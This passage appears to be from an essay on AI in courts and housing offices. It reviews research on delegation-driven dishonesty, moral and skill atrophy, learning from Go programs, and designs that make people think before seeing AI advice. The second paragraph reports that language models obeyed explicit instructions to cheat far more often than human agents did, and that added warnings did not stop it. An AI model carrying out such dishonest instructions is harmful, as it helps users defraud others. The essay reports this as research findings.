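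### Cheating through a machine

Handing over a task may affect people's honesty as well as their attention. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues report 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants watched a die roll and earned more money if the number reported was higher. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine report it.

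About 95 per cent of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had to write explicit rules for the machine. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they just had to choose a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. People who chose a goal never had to tell the machine to lie, or perhaps even admit to themselves that they wanted it to.

The researchers also let people write instructions in ordinary language to human agents or to language models. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans. But when the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were far more likely to obey than the human agents, many of whom acted as a safeguard by refusing. Adding warnings to the models' instructions made them obey less often but usually did not eliminate the cheating.

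Rolling a die for small sums is very different from deciding a court case, and Renner earns nothing by evicting Pell. The finding applies better to the housing office. An official who would never write "ignore the hospital records" might tell a system to recover as many empty flats as possible and not ask how it did so. The experiment suggests that a city should make officials state the rules they want a machine to follow, so that they have to see what they are asking for.

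### Does moral judgment wither?

Köbis and colleagues studied how people behave while they are delegating, but Günther worries about how years of delegating will affect them. If machines make everyone comply with the law, people no longer need to work out what a norm requires or find the motivation to follow it, and he expects those abilities to decline. He cites two warnings from 2010, Ian Kerr's of a "moral disability" and Seana Shiffrin's of "moral atrophy".

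Kerr was writing about digital locks, the software that stops people from copying music or films. Drawing heavily on Aristotle, he argued that people become honest by practising honesty, and that someone who cannot do wrong gets no practice. Shiffrin thought that legal standards such as "reasonable" or "fair", which lawyers often criticise as vague, could be useful because their vagueness makes citizens ask what they owe one another. The sixty-night clause requires Pell's neighbours only to count nights. If the statute instead let them stay away for a "reasonable" time, they would have to think about the families on the waiting list.

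Günther adds two political dangers. If a computer set a different limit for each tenant, say 60 nights for Pell and 75 for her neighbour, neither could put herself in the other's place or tell whether the other had been treated fairly. He fears that solidarity among citizens would break down. People might also lose the ability to criticise the law itself. If Pell's front door had automatically locked her out on the sixtieth night, there would have been no hearing, no judge to object and perhaps no newspaper story, and the legislature would have had less reason to amend the clause.

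The political argument is convincing even if nobody's moral skill declines, because people need occasions to notice a bad law. The psychological claim needs evidence, since people have long lived behind locked doors and still know that theft is wrong. Günther finds it hard to object to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car. He is concerned with how far automation goes, but neither he nor Kerr measures how much is too much.

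Researchers have tested the idea mostly on other skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Moral judgment may also hold up better than a perceptual skill like spotting growths, because people practise it at home and at work. To test Günther's claim directly, researchers would have to follow judges or officials for years and compare how well those who used AI and those who didn't handled cases without it.

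### Machines that argue back

The opposite could also happen. A judge whose machine kept raising points that she had missed might become better at finding them herself.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players of the board game Go made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after AI programs began to beat the best humans. Players also made more novel moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves. They could not use the programs during a match, so they must have learned from them. But Go has a clear winner, so a program can show a player that her move was bad, whereas nobody can show a judge in the same way that her ruling was unjust.

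How a machine affects people's own thinking seems to depend a great deal on how they use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but did 17 per cent worse on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it, or take some other step that made them think. Participants liked these designs least, so a busy court might be tempted to drop them.

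For Renner, this favours a machine that presents the best case against her provisional ruling only after she has read the file and written down the ruling with her reasons. If she had been inclined to evict Pell, that case might include the question of who owned the bus. The risk is that the case will be too persuasive, and will lead her to abandon a sound ruling as easily as an unsound one.

A court could find out by giving some judges an AI draft before they decide, others an AI challenge after they decide, and a third group no AI at all. The case files would contain planted errors, and outside experts would rate the rulings without knowing which group had written them. A good challenge should lead judges to abandon more bad rulings than good ones. After a year, all the judges should decide another set of cases without help, to show whether the AI had improved or weakened their judgment.
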